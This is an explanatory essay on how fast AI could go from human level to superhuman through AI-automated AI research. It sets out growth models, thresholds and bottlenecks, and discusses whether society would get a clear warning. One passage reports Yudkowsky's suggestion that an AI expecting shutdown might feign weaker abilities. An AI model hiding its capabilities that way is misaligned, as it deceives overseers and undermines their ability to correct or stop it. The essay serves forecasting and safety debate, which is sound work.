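# Takeoff speed and the missing fire alarm: how fast human-level AI could become superhuman, and whether anyone would be warned

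## What takeoff speed and a fire alarm mean

Takeoff speed is how long artificial intelligence would take to go from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond any human's. Guesses have ranged from a few hours to several decades. The speed matters because it determines how much people could do during the transition. If it took ten years, engineers could study systems a little weaker than the ones that worry them, and governments could pass laws, find their flaws and amend them. If it took a week, people would have to rely almost entirely on precautions already in place.

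People also disagree about whether anyone would know beforehand that human-level AI was close. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no event would ever make it clear to everyone at once that the time to act had come. People have used the phrase "fire alarm" in discussing the question since.

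### AGI, superhuman AI and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. This definition is loose, and more precise ones conflict. Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 essay about a new model from the AI company Anthropic, instead requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. The essay's standard is higher but covers less work, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. It leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one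 task among many.

Agreeing on the facts does little to settle what counts as AGI. In 2023, a team of researchers reported seeing "sparks" of AGI in one of the most capable models of the day. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that both sides of the debate largely agreed about what the model had done, but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 is therefore of little use to a reader until the forecaster defines AGI.

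The current dispute over whether AGI already exists has the same problem. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. In November Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

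An AI is superhuman in a domain if it is better at it than the best humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. When people discuss takeoff, they have in mind an AI that would be superhuman across all intellectual work.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level general AI (AGI) to AI far beyond human level. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. "FOOM" is an informal word for a takeoff that is both very fast and local, meaning that it happens inside one project or even one machine while the rest of the world carries on much as before. Takeoff speed is a separate question from when AGI will arrive, so someone can expect AGI as late as 2060 and still expect the takeoff to last only a few days.

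The start of a takeoff is harder to identify than the definition suggests. A reader commenting on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* imagined that being "fully human" takes three traits, A, B and C, and that AI acquires them one at a time. Researchers keep improving A while they struggle with B and C, so A is probably far above human level by the time the last trait reaches it. In that case, the first system to qualify as AGI would already be superhuman in several domains, and part of the takeoff would be over before anyone agreed that it had begun.

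### Good's idea and the people who took it up

The idea that machines might quickly surpass humans is about as old as computing. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a remark that *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists among the early statements of the idea. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, proposed the mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, usually cited as 1965) opened by claiming that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good reasoned that such a machine, far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines, and so could design better machines still. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow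 and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument starts from a machine that is already far beyond humans, so it does not cover the climb from human level to that point. Good also does not estimate how long any of this would take. Later writers start from human-level AI instead. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole, and people now argue about that version.

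The name for the process Good described is recursive self-improvement: AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI, which then contributes more. The term has a messy history. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observe that some writers apply it whenever a technology contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost any technology ever made, while others keep it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. They prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even when the number of human researchers and the supply of computing hardware stay fixed. The difference is easy to see in a small case. A coding assistant that makes the staff of an AI company 5 percent more productive takes part in recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, and it may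 be nowhere near enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues also take issue with Good's "unquestionably", because the explosion may fail to come if new ideas get harder to find or if some necessary input runs short. (They use "intelligence explosion" itself more strictly than Good did, for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.)

Three people have shaped most of the argument since Good. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that an AI's growth should be much sharper than human growth has been, because an AI could put its gains back into faster processors and better algorithms for itself, which humans have never been able to do with their brains. The economist Robin Hanson had argued against this view in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He said that tools become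 effective through thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, which leaves little room for one small team or machine to get far ahead of everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also argues for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), because an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it.

The camps are less sharply divided than such summaries suggest. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a later debate between the two men. He also uses the terms in his own way, with "fast takeoff" suggesting a breakthrough inside a small group and "slow takeoff" defined by how quickly world economic output doubles.

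### Three meanings of "fast"

Someone who says takeoff will be fast may be predicting a break from the earlier trend, a steep rate of progress, or a short stretch of calendar time. These are separate predictions, and much of the disagreement over takeoff comes from people switching between them.

A break from the trend is usually called a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures its size by how many years of progress at the previous rate would have produced the same improvement. If a score has been climbing 10 points a year and a new system adds 50 points overnight, that is a five-year discontinuity. The rate of progress is the slope of the curve, whether or not the slope has changed recently. Calendar time depends on both the slope and the distance to cover, and it is what matters to a legislature or a safety team, because they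 work in weeks and months.

An invented series shows how far these can separate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI with an effective IQ of 0.1 that triples every year. Suppose that 100 on this scale is human level and 200 is far beyond it. (Nobody has such a scale, and real IQ scores do not work this way.)

| End of year | Score | Gain during the year |
|---|---|---|
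| 0 | 0.1 | – |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 24.3 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 72.9 | 48.6 |
| 7 | 218.7 | 145.8 |

Each score in the table is three times the one before, so anyone who plotted the first few on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications, could have predicted the rest by extending a straight line. But the system stays below human level for six years, then passes 100 about three and a half months into year seven and 200 about eleven months in. The takeoff lasts seven and a half months. In the essay, a year's rise from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a third-tier journal, while a year's rise from 66 to 200 transforms everything in society. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerously steep to ski.

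If the score rose by 10 percent a year, the climb from 100 to 200 would take a little over seven years, on a curve as smooth as the first. If a single discovery then lifted the score from 60 to 100 in a day, that would be a discontinuity worth more than five years of earlier progress. It would make headlines, but at the same 10 percent growth rate the climb from 100 to 200 would still take seven years. So a slow takeoff can follow a dramatic jump, and a takeoff can also happen within a few months without any jump.

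Whether a jump occurred can also depend on how an observer extrapolates past progress, and AI Impacts acknowledges using judgment to decide how. In the table, an observer who expected year seven to repeat the 48.6 points of year six would have seen three years of progress arrive in one and called it a discontinuity, while the observer with the logarithmic paper would have seen nothing unusual. In real life, nobody may know which quantity to plot until afterwards. This is roughly Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano, that progress can look gradual in hindsight on the right measure and still shock people who were watching other measures.

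### Why a warning is a separate question

A fire alarm for AGI, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a signal before AGI exists that makes it common knowledge that AGI is near and makes it socially safe to act on that. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Ten people in an office may all smell smoke and go on typing because each is unsure what the other nine make of it. Once the alarm rings, they can all get up without embarrassment, even though Yudkowsky notes in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He allows that there may be plenty of early signs of AGI, the equivalent of smoke, but claims that they are "always going to be arguable".

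Takeoff speed and the fire alarm are separate questions. Takeoff speed describes what AI systems do after they reach human level, while a fire alarm concerns what people believe, and believe about each other, before that point. A slow takeoff may well be more likely than a fast one to come with a warning. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* comes close to treating the two questions as one. It describes a slow takeoff in which it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation turns dangerous, and a fast one in which conventional wisdom still puts transformative AI thirty years away when it arrives.

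People might not recognise a slow takeoff, partly because they get used to change. If each year's system is only somewhat better than the last, there may be no year in which anyone feels the need to act. The signs can also be missing from the places where people look. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that regulators might keep capable systems off the market, so that self-driving cars could work for years without showing up in economic statistics. He also suggested that an AI that expected humans to switch it off might pretend to be less able than it was. Some writers doubt that there is a moment to recognise. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no capability threshold has any particular significance, so the arrival of AGI would be unobservable. If that is right, there would be no definite event to trigger an alarm.

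A fast takeoff, on the other hand, could be widely expected. Yudkowsky borrows a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers spot an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. Russell's point was that people should start preparing at once, but the case also shows that a sudden event can come with long notice. The landing might take an afternoon, but people would have known about it, and known that everyone else knew, for decades. In the invented series, if researchers had trusted the scale, they could have named the month in which the score would pass 100 by the end of year four, and the public could have spent more than two years preparing for a takeoff of seven and a half months.

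A missing alarm matters more if takeoff is fast. If takeoff lasts ten years, people who failed to see AGI coming can still respond once it exists, and they have time to recover from mistakes. If it lasts a few months, most of their response has to be under way before takeoff starts, based on evidence that their colleagues may still be calling inconclusive.

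## How AI that does AI research could speed itself up

People who expect a takeoff of months rather than decades usually argue that AI might do the research that improves AI. I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine designing its successors. Most people who make the argument today instead imagine a company using its current AI model to work out how to train the next one.

### One turn of the loop

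Suppose a company's model can do the daily work of a researcher. It suggests a change to the training method, writes the code, runs a small experiment and finds that the change works. With the new method, the company needs only half as much compute to train a model as good as the one it has, so it can use its full supply to train a better one. A different discovery might halve the compute needed to run the model, so the company could run twice as many copies on the same chips. Either way, the company starts the next round with more research capacity and should find the next improvement sooner, unless that improvement is much harder to find.

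Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on software because a company can use better software almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The chip industry has long had a similar feedback loop, since engineers design new chips with the help of programs that run on current ones. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could take over one research task after another until people did very few of them. They roughly estimate that if AI reached expert level and cost no more to run than it does now, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on the compute it already has.

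In another feedback loop, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model but expect it to be slower. The argument for a fast takeoff depends mostly on what software could do with a fixed stock of hardware.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks what return an AI would get if it used its thinking to improve its own ability to think. He begins with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron produces is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows.

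Fermi's pile had a neutron multiplication factor, k, of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, as the split atoms broke down further, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pile illustrates that growth depends both on how much each round returns and on how long a round takes, though Yudkowsky warns that uranium is not intelligent and that he is not arguing by analogy.

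An AI that works on itself might gain too little from each round to keep improving. In what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that does 1,000 units of work on itself might gain only the logarithm of 1,000, which is 3. If it puts those 3 units back in, the gain rises to about 3.001. Somewhat better returns would produce an "intelligence combustion", in which AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work and the economy grows faster, but no single AI gets far ahead of the others. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. An intelligence explosion requires both returns well above the threshold and short rounds.

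Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, partly because of how human intelligence evolved. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains do not seem to have become much harder to improve as they got smarter. He admits that this argument is very simplified. It is also about how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is for engineers to improve AI.

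Yudkowsky's other reason is that an AI could reinvest its gains in itself, and would prefer investments with quick returns. He compares an investment that returns 100 times the outlay in a year with one that returns 1.001 times the outlay every hour. After a year of reinvestment, the hourly one has multiplied the original stake more than 6,000 times. This is why he thinks a self-improving AI would work on its software before it considered building chip factories.

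Yudkowsky also describes a conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose graph showed Moore's law (the steady doubling of computing power) continuing at the same pace even after a cheap computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky thought this made no sense, because engineers produce the trend, so faster engineers should speed it up. If human researchers double computing speed in 18 months, and the researchers then run on the computers they design, the next doubling should take 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The total time would never exceed 36 months, however many doublings there were. He does not believe those figures, since physical limits would interfere, but he does believe that progress would be much faster than the old trend.

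Hanson distrusts reasoning of this kind. He would rather rely on concepts that have already proved useful on familiar problems. Nobody has directly measured how the difficulty of chip design grows. Yudkowsky replies with an extreme case. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours would do 1.5 million years of thinking in 18 months, and it would be strange if they still needed all of it to produce the next generation of chips. That seems right, but it shows only that the trend would break at some point. How sharply it would break depends on how fast the difficulty rises.

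### The growth law

Economists have a standard equation for this, from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. Cunningham and colleagues are among several groups who have applied it to AI:

rate of improvement = constant × (research input)^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency. If researchers halve the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, A doubles. Measured by the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, A had risen about 700-fold by 2026.

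The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much effort is wasted when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this effect "stepping on toes".

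The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves A at the same percentage rate every year. By the time A has doubled, that rate has fallen by about 29 percent if β is 0.5 and by half if β is 1.

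Whenever β is above zero, steady percentage growth requires more and more research, which in the past has mostly meant more and more people. Jones suggested that better technology had supported a growing population, which supplied the extra researchers. On this account, even the economy before AI had a feedback loop, but a very slow one, because new researchers had to be born and educated.

AI researchers would multiply much faster. Ord sets out the usual calculation, in which the amount of AI labour is the available compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If compute is fixed, research input is then proportional to A, and the law becomes:

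rate of improvement = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with A, so progress accelerates. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The formula gives Yudkowsky's sequence of 18, 9 and 4.5 months when λ is 1 and β is 0, meaning that no effort is wasted and research gets no harder. Chipmaking did get harder. Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel had to spend exponentially more on each generation, though the power of its chips doubled faster than its spending. In Jones's law, if growth is steady and output doubles faster than input, λ is larger than β, so Intel's record is some evidence for his view. However, Intel's money paid for factories as well as engineers. Chan and colleagues point out that returns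 look higher when the input includes capital as well as labour, and the software loop would have only labour as an input.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay the same. If a company hires 1 percent more researchers and makes discoveries 0.5 percent faster, the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers is 0.5. The exponents in Jones's law are the elasticities of the rate of improvement, λ with respect to research input and 1−β with respect to A.

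Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to state a more general condition, which applies even when people still do much of the research. In their model a higher A gives more capable AI, and more capable AI finds improvements to A faster. They call this the core loop. A also affects the next improvement directly, since earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder, and the size of that effect is the self-feedback elasticity. AI progress keeps accelerating, with no additional people or chips, if:

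self-feedback elasticity + (elasticity of AI capability to A × elasticity of the rate of improvement to AI capability) > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that the self-feedback elasticity is 0.4, that a 1 percent rise in A makes the AI 0.8 percent more capable, and that a 1 percent rise in capability speeds up improvement by 0.5 percent. The core loop contributes 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, which brings the total to 0.8. When A rises by 10 percent, the company then makes improvements about 8 percent faster. A's percentage growth rate still falls, because A is now 10 percent larger and improvements would have to come 10 percent faster to keep that rate steady. If the AI later becomes more useful in research, so that a 1 percent rise in capability speeds up improvement by 0.9 percent, the total becomes 0.4 + 0.72, or 1.12. A 10 percent rise in A then speeds up improvement by about 11 percent, which is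 enough to make A's percentage growth rate rise.

When AI does all the research and research input is proportional to A, the core loop contributes an elasticity of λ. Self-feedback contributes 1−β, so the sum exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β, as before.

The elasticities in the core loop multiply, so a single one near zero is enough to stop the loop from sustaining itself. An AI that became brilliant at everything except AI research would contribute almost nothing to it. The opposite case, an AI that improves mainly at AI research, is more worrying for anyone trying to forecast a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the loop only requires improvement in the abilities useful for AI research. A company's models could get better at writing training code faster and faster while improving at the old rate, or hardly at all, at running a business. Progress in algorithms would then be accelerating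 and sustaining itself without a full takeoff.

The elasticities can also change as AI improves, so a loop that passes the threshold this year may drop below it next year, after what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

### How long ten doublings take

Progress accelerates once the threshold is passed, but passing it does not determine how quickly. Suppose that AI does all the research, that research input is proportional to A, and that the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues use the same rule in their calculations. After ten doublings, A is 1,024 times its starting value.

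| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.7 months | 1.8 months | 56 months |
| 0.1 | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | 90 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| −0.1 | 12.9 months | 22.4 months | 167 months |

A loop with λ−β at 0.1 is past the threshold, so its growth accelerates. Yet ten doublings still take seven and a half years, compared with ten years at steady growth. The second doubling would arrive less than a month early, which an observer might reasonably put down to luck. Even at 0.3, the ten doublings take more than four and a half years. Nobody knows how many doublings of A separate human-level AI from AI far beyond it, so the table does not give the length of a takeoff, but an accelerating loop could clearly produce a slow one.

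The starting speed matters at least as much. If the first doubling took one month rather than 12, every figure in the table would shrink to a twelfth. The loop in the bottom row, where progress is slowing, would take about 14 months in all, far less than the accelerating loops whose first doubling took 12 months.

Researchers often report the ratio of λ to β, which they call r (Ord uses the letter for something else). A loop accelerates if r is above 1, but how quickly its doublings shorten depends on the difference between λ and β. A loop with λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6 has a lower r than one with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1 (1.5 versus 2), but it accelerates faster because the difference is 0.3 rather than 0.1.

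Any steady advantage of λ over β leads to dramatic acceleration if it lasts long enough. With a difference of 0.3, the first ten doublings take 56 months, and under the formula the infinitely many remaining doublings take only eight more. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. His main objection is that the formula treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI could use each discovery the instant it made it. A gain has to go round the loop before it can help produce the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He shows that if the generation time has any lower limit above zero, A cannot become infinite in finite time, whatever the gain from each round.

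He thinks a lower limit is very likely. An AI might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better method of pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months to improve a model, and a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. In the top row of the table, the tenth doubling takes less than two months, which is less time than many large training runs take today. The smooth formula is already doubtful by then, unless the company can improve its models without retraining them from scratch.

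Ord finds another scenario plausible, in which growth would accelerate while AI shortened the generation time, settle at a fast but constant percentage rate once that time could shrink no further, and level off as AI approached some ceiling. This takeoff could still be very fast by human standards. Fermi's nuclear pile was also self-sustaining, but he had time to switch it off because some of the neutrons were released late.

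### More researchers or better ones

All these calculations measure research input with a single number, which assumes that enough weak researchers could match a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that nobody believes this about people. He says the standard law implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

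Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the company has a vast supply of labour for some tasks but must wait for people to finish the others. Improving only capability lets AI do more of the tasks but spreads the same compute more thinly across them. Acceleration lasts only if both improve fast enough, and the slower one limits the pace. In the simplest case, where efficiency rises in step with A, the efficiency requirement is again that λ exceeds β. Tadepalli's test is harder to pass because capability must also improve fast enough.

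Yudkowsky makes the same complaint but draws a more alarming conclusion. He expects bigger or faster minds to be worth more than extra copies of a mind, and better-designed minds to be worth more still, since no number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of one human. An AI company can invest in all of these, so counting only copies could badly underestimate the result. Ord partly agrees. He says a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a "labour explosion", and treats it as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

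So treating researchers as a headcount could make an explosion look either too likely or too unlikely. Tadepalli's objection seems to matter more while AI still cannot do some important tasks, and Yudkowsky's would matter more once AI could do all of them and kept getting better.

### Why "unquestionably" does not follow

Even if each ultraintelligent machine designs a better one, as Good expected, an intelligence explosion may not follow. Suppose these machines do all the research, λ is 0.5 and β is 1. If the first doubling of A takes 12 months, the second takes 17 and the third takes 24. The tenth takes more than 22 years, and all ten take about 75 years.

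Good's argument depends on how much better each machine is than the one that designed it. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the missing premise a "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a designer's intelligence must produce an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. That may be true of AI, but it does not follow just because the designer is a machine, or even because it is smarter than we are.

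Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough to guarantee an explosion, and it may not be necessary either. In Tadepalli's model, some share of research tasks always remains for humans, but acceleration can still sustain itself if that share shrinks quickly enough. Anyone who waits for full automation as a warning sign could miss the start of the explosion.

A loop that eventually fizzles could still be very fast at first. Suppose that on the day AI takes over the research, the company's research input jumps a thousandfold because it can run so many copies. With λ at 0.5, progress becomes about 32 times faster. With β at 1, as in the example above, each doubling still takes longer than the one before, but the first now takes less than two weeks and all ten take a little over two years. Good's "unquestionably" would still be wrong, since this loop never passes the threshold, but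 a government might have only about two years to respond. Real companies may get much less benefit from such a jump, because experiments also need compute and some tasks may be hard to automate.

Whether actual AI research is above or below the threshold depends on numbers that are hard to get. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say the most uncertain relationship in their model is how much a rise in AI capability would speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

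## What could slow the loop, and how strong it is now

AI speeds up some kinds of AI research work far more than others. If AI writes code a hundred times faster but each experiment takes as long as before, a company ends up with finished code waiting for chips. The first resource to run short limits how far the feedback loop can run. The most direct estimate puts the loop in 2026 below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but the estimate is rough and the loop seems to be getting stronger.

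### Work that still needs people

Suppose that AI does 90 percent of the tasks in AI research instantly and for free, and people still have to do the other 10 percent. If research needs every task in a fixed proportion, it can go at most ten times faster, because the researchers can now spend all their time on a tenth of the work. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report on how the company uses its own Claude models, describes an example in which Claude began producing so much code that human review became a new bottleneck.

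The tenfold limit could be too low. In Tadepalli's model, plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another, so a team that can run far more experiments may get by with less care in choosing them. At his central value for this effect, unlimited AI labour on 90 percent of the tasks would raise research output at most about 370-fold. But nobody has measured the effect for AI research, and he takes the value from another model of AI automation.

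The work that remains for people is mostly judgment about which problems to choose, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. Researchers often call this taste. Anthropic tested it with 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had chosen a bad next step. Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step, and another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and 64 percent for its best model in April 2026. The test favored the models because it used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

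Anthropic replies that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and seldom from brilliant ideas, so a few people with good judgment could direct a great deal of AI labour. That seems plausible for improvements to existing methods, but this arrangement would help less if the next big gain required a new kind of architecture.

### Compute for experiments

New training methods have to be tested, and most research compute goes to this testing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. If AI supplied a thousand times as many ideas but the company had no more chips to test them on, the extra ideas would be worth much less unless careful thought could replace some of the testing.

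Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table shows the factor by which research output rises when research labour grows and compute for experiments stays fixed. It uses the standard formula with equal weights on the two inputs.

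| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

When σ is 0.5, a million times as much labour can only double output. The loop would then stall however many AI researchers the company had, unless past discoveries made new ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, call that exception fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, limited compute for experiments does not stop the loop, and the outcome depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

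Better researchers waste fewer experiments, and they can often learn from a small model what they would otherwise have tested on a large one. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on large models too.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded to each 1 percent change in relative prices by raising compute per employee by more than 1 percent, the inputs are substitutes. If they raised it by less, the inputs are complements. In symbols:

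ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The equation gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. If a useful experiment has to be close in size to the company's largest models, a company with ten times the compute and models ten times as large can run no more experiments than before. When they allowed for this by adding training compute to the equation, σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

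So the same records can support a self-sustaining loop or come close to ruling one out, depending on how large an experiment has to be. The records are also poor, and Whitfill and Wu did not have research compute for each company and year. They relied on a news report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio throughout. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

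The 2.58 estimate is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, it dropped to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. The estimate based on large experiments stayed near or below zero in all their checks, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because they had calculated research compute from training compute and then used training compute to explain it. Their paper is more useful for identifying the right question than for answering it. A company could learn more by giving some research teams extra compute and others extra staff, and comparing what they achieve.

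### Chips for AI researchers, large training runs and data

AI systems that do research need chips, and chips running them can't also be training models or serving customers. With a fixed stock of chips, a company can get more AI labour by making the AI run on less compute or by taking chips away from other uses. OpenAI appears to have done a good deal of this reallocation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth can't continue for long, because the share can't exceed 100%.

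Training compute could also run short because some improvements only help large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest models. Tadepalli reports that the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100 and efficiency is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling efficiency to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but raising efficiency to 1,000 adds nothing more without additional training compute. Under this formula, AI researchers could produce a burst of progress that stopped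 at the limit of the hardware. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more optimistic reading of the record, in which companies looked for methods that suited large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If their compute stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them.

Getting more compute also depends partly on politics. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

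Data could also run short. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better training data, and removing the bad data from a dataset only helps once. But AI could help produce data for later stages of training, for instance by designing practice tasks whose answers a computer can check. Some researchers think better algorithms mostly help a model learn more from the data it already has, which would make a shortage less serious.

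Any of these shortages could stop an acceleration after it began. In their note for METR, two members of Cunningham's team say they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a limit that depends on how hard the remaining discoveries are. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them slowly, while an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps) picks the low ones quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the rest. If s is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and h and a measure the work done by humans and agents, then:

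share of apples left = s × e^−(h+a) + (1 − s) × e^−h

Suppose that the agent can reach 40 percent of the apples and no human is helping. The first unit of agent work picks about 25 percent of the tree, the next unit picks 9 percent, and the two after that pick less than 5 percent between them. However much the company spends, 60 percent of the apples stay on the tree. One agent may therefore do as much as a person does in a week, while two agents do much less than a person does in two. (Cunningham and Shetty put the reach of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, which gives some idea of the precision.)

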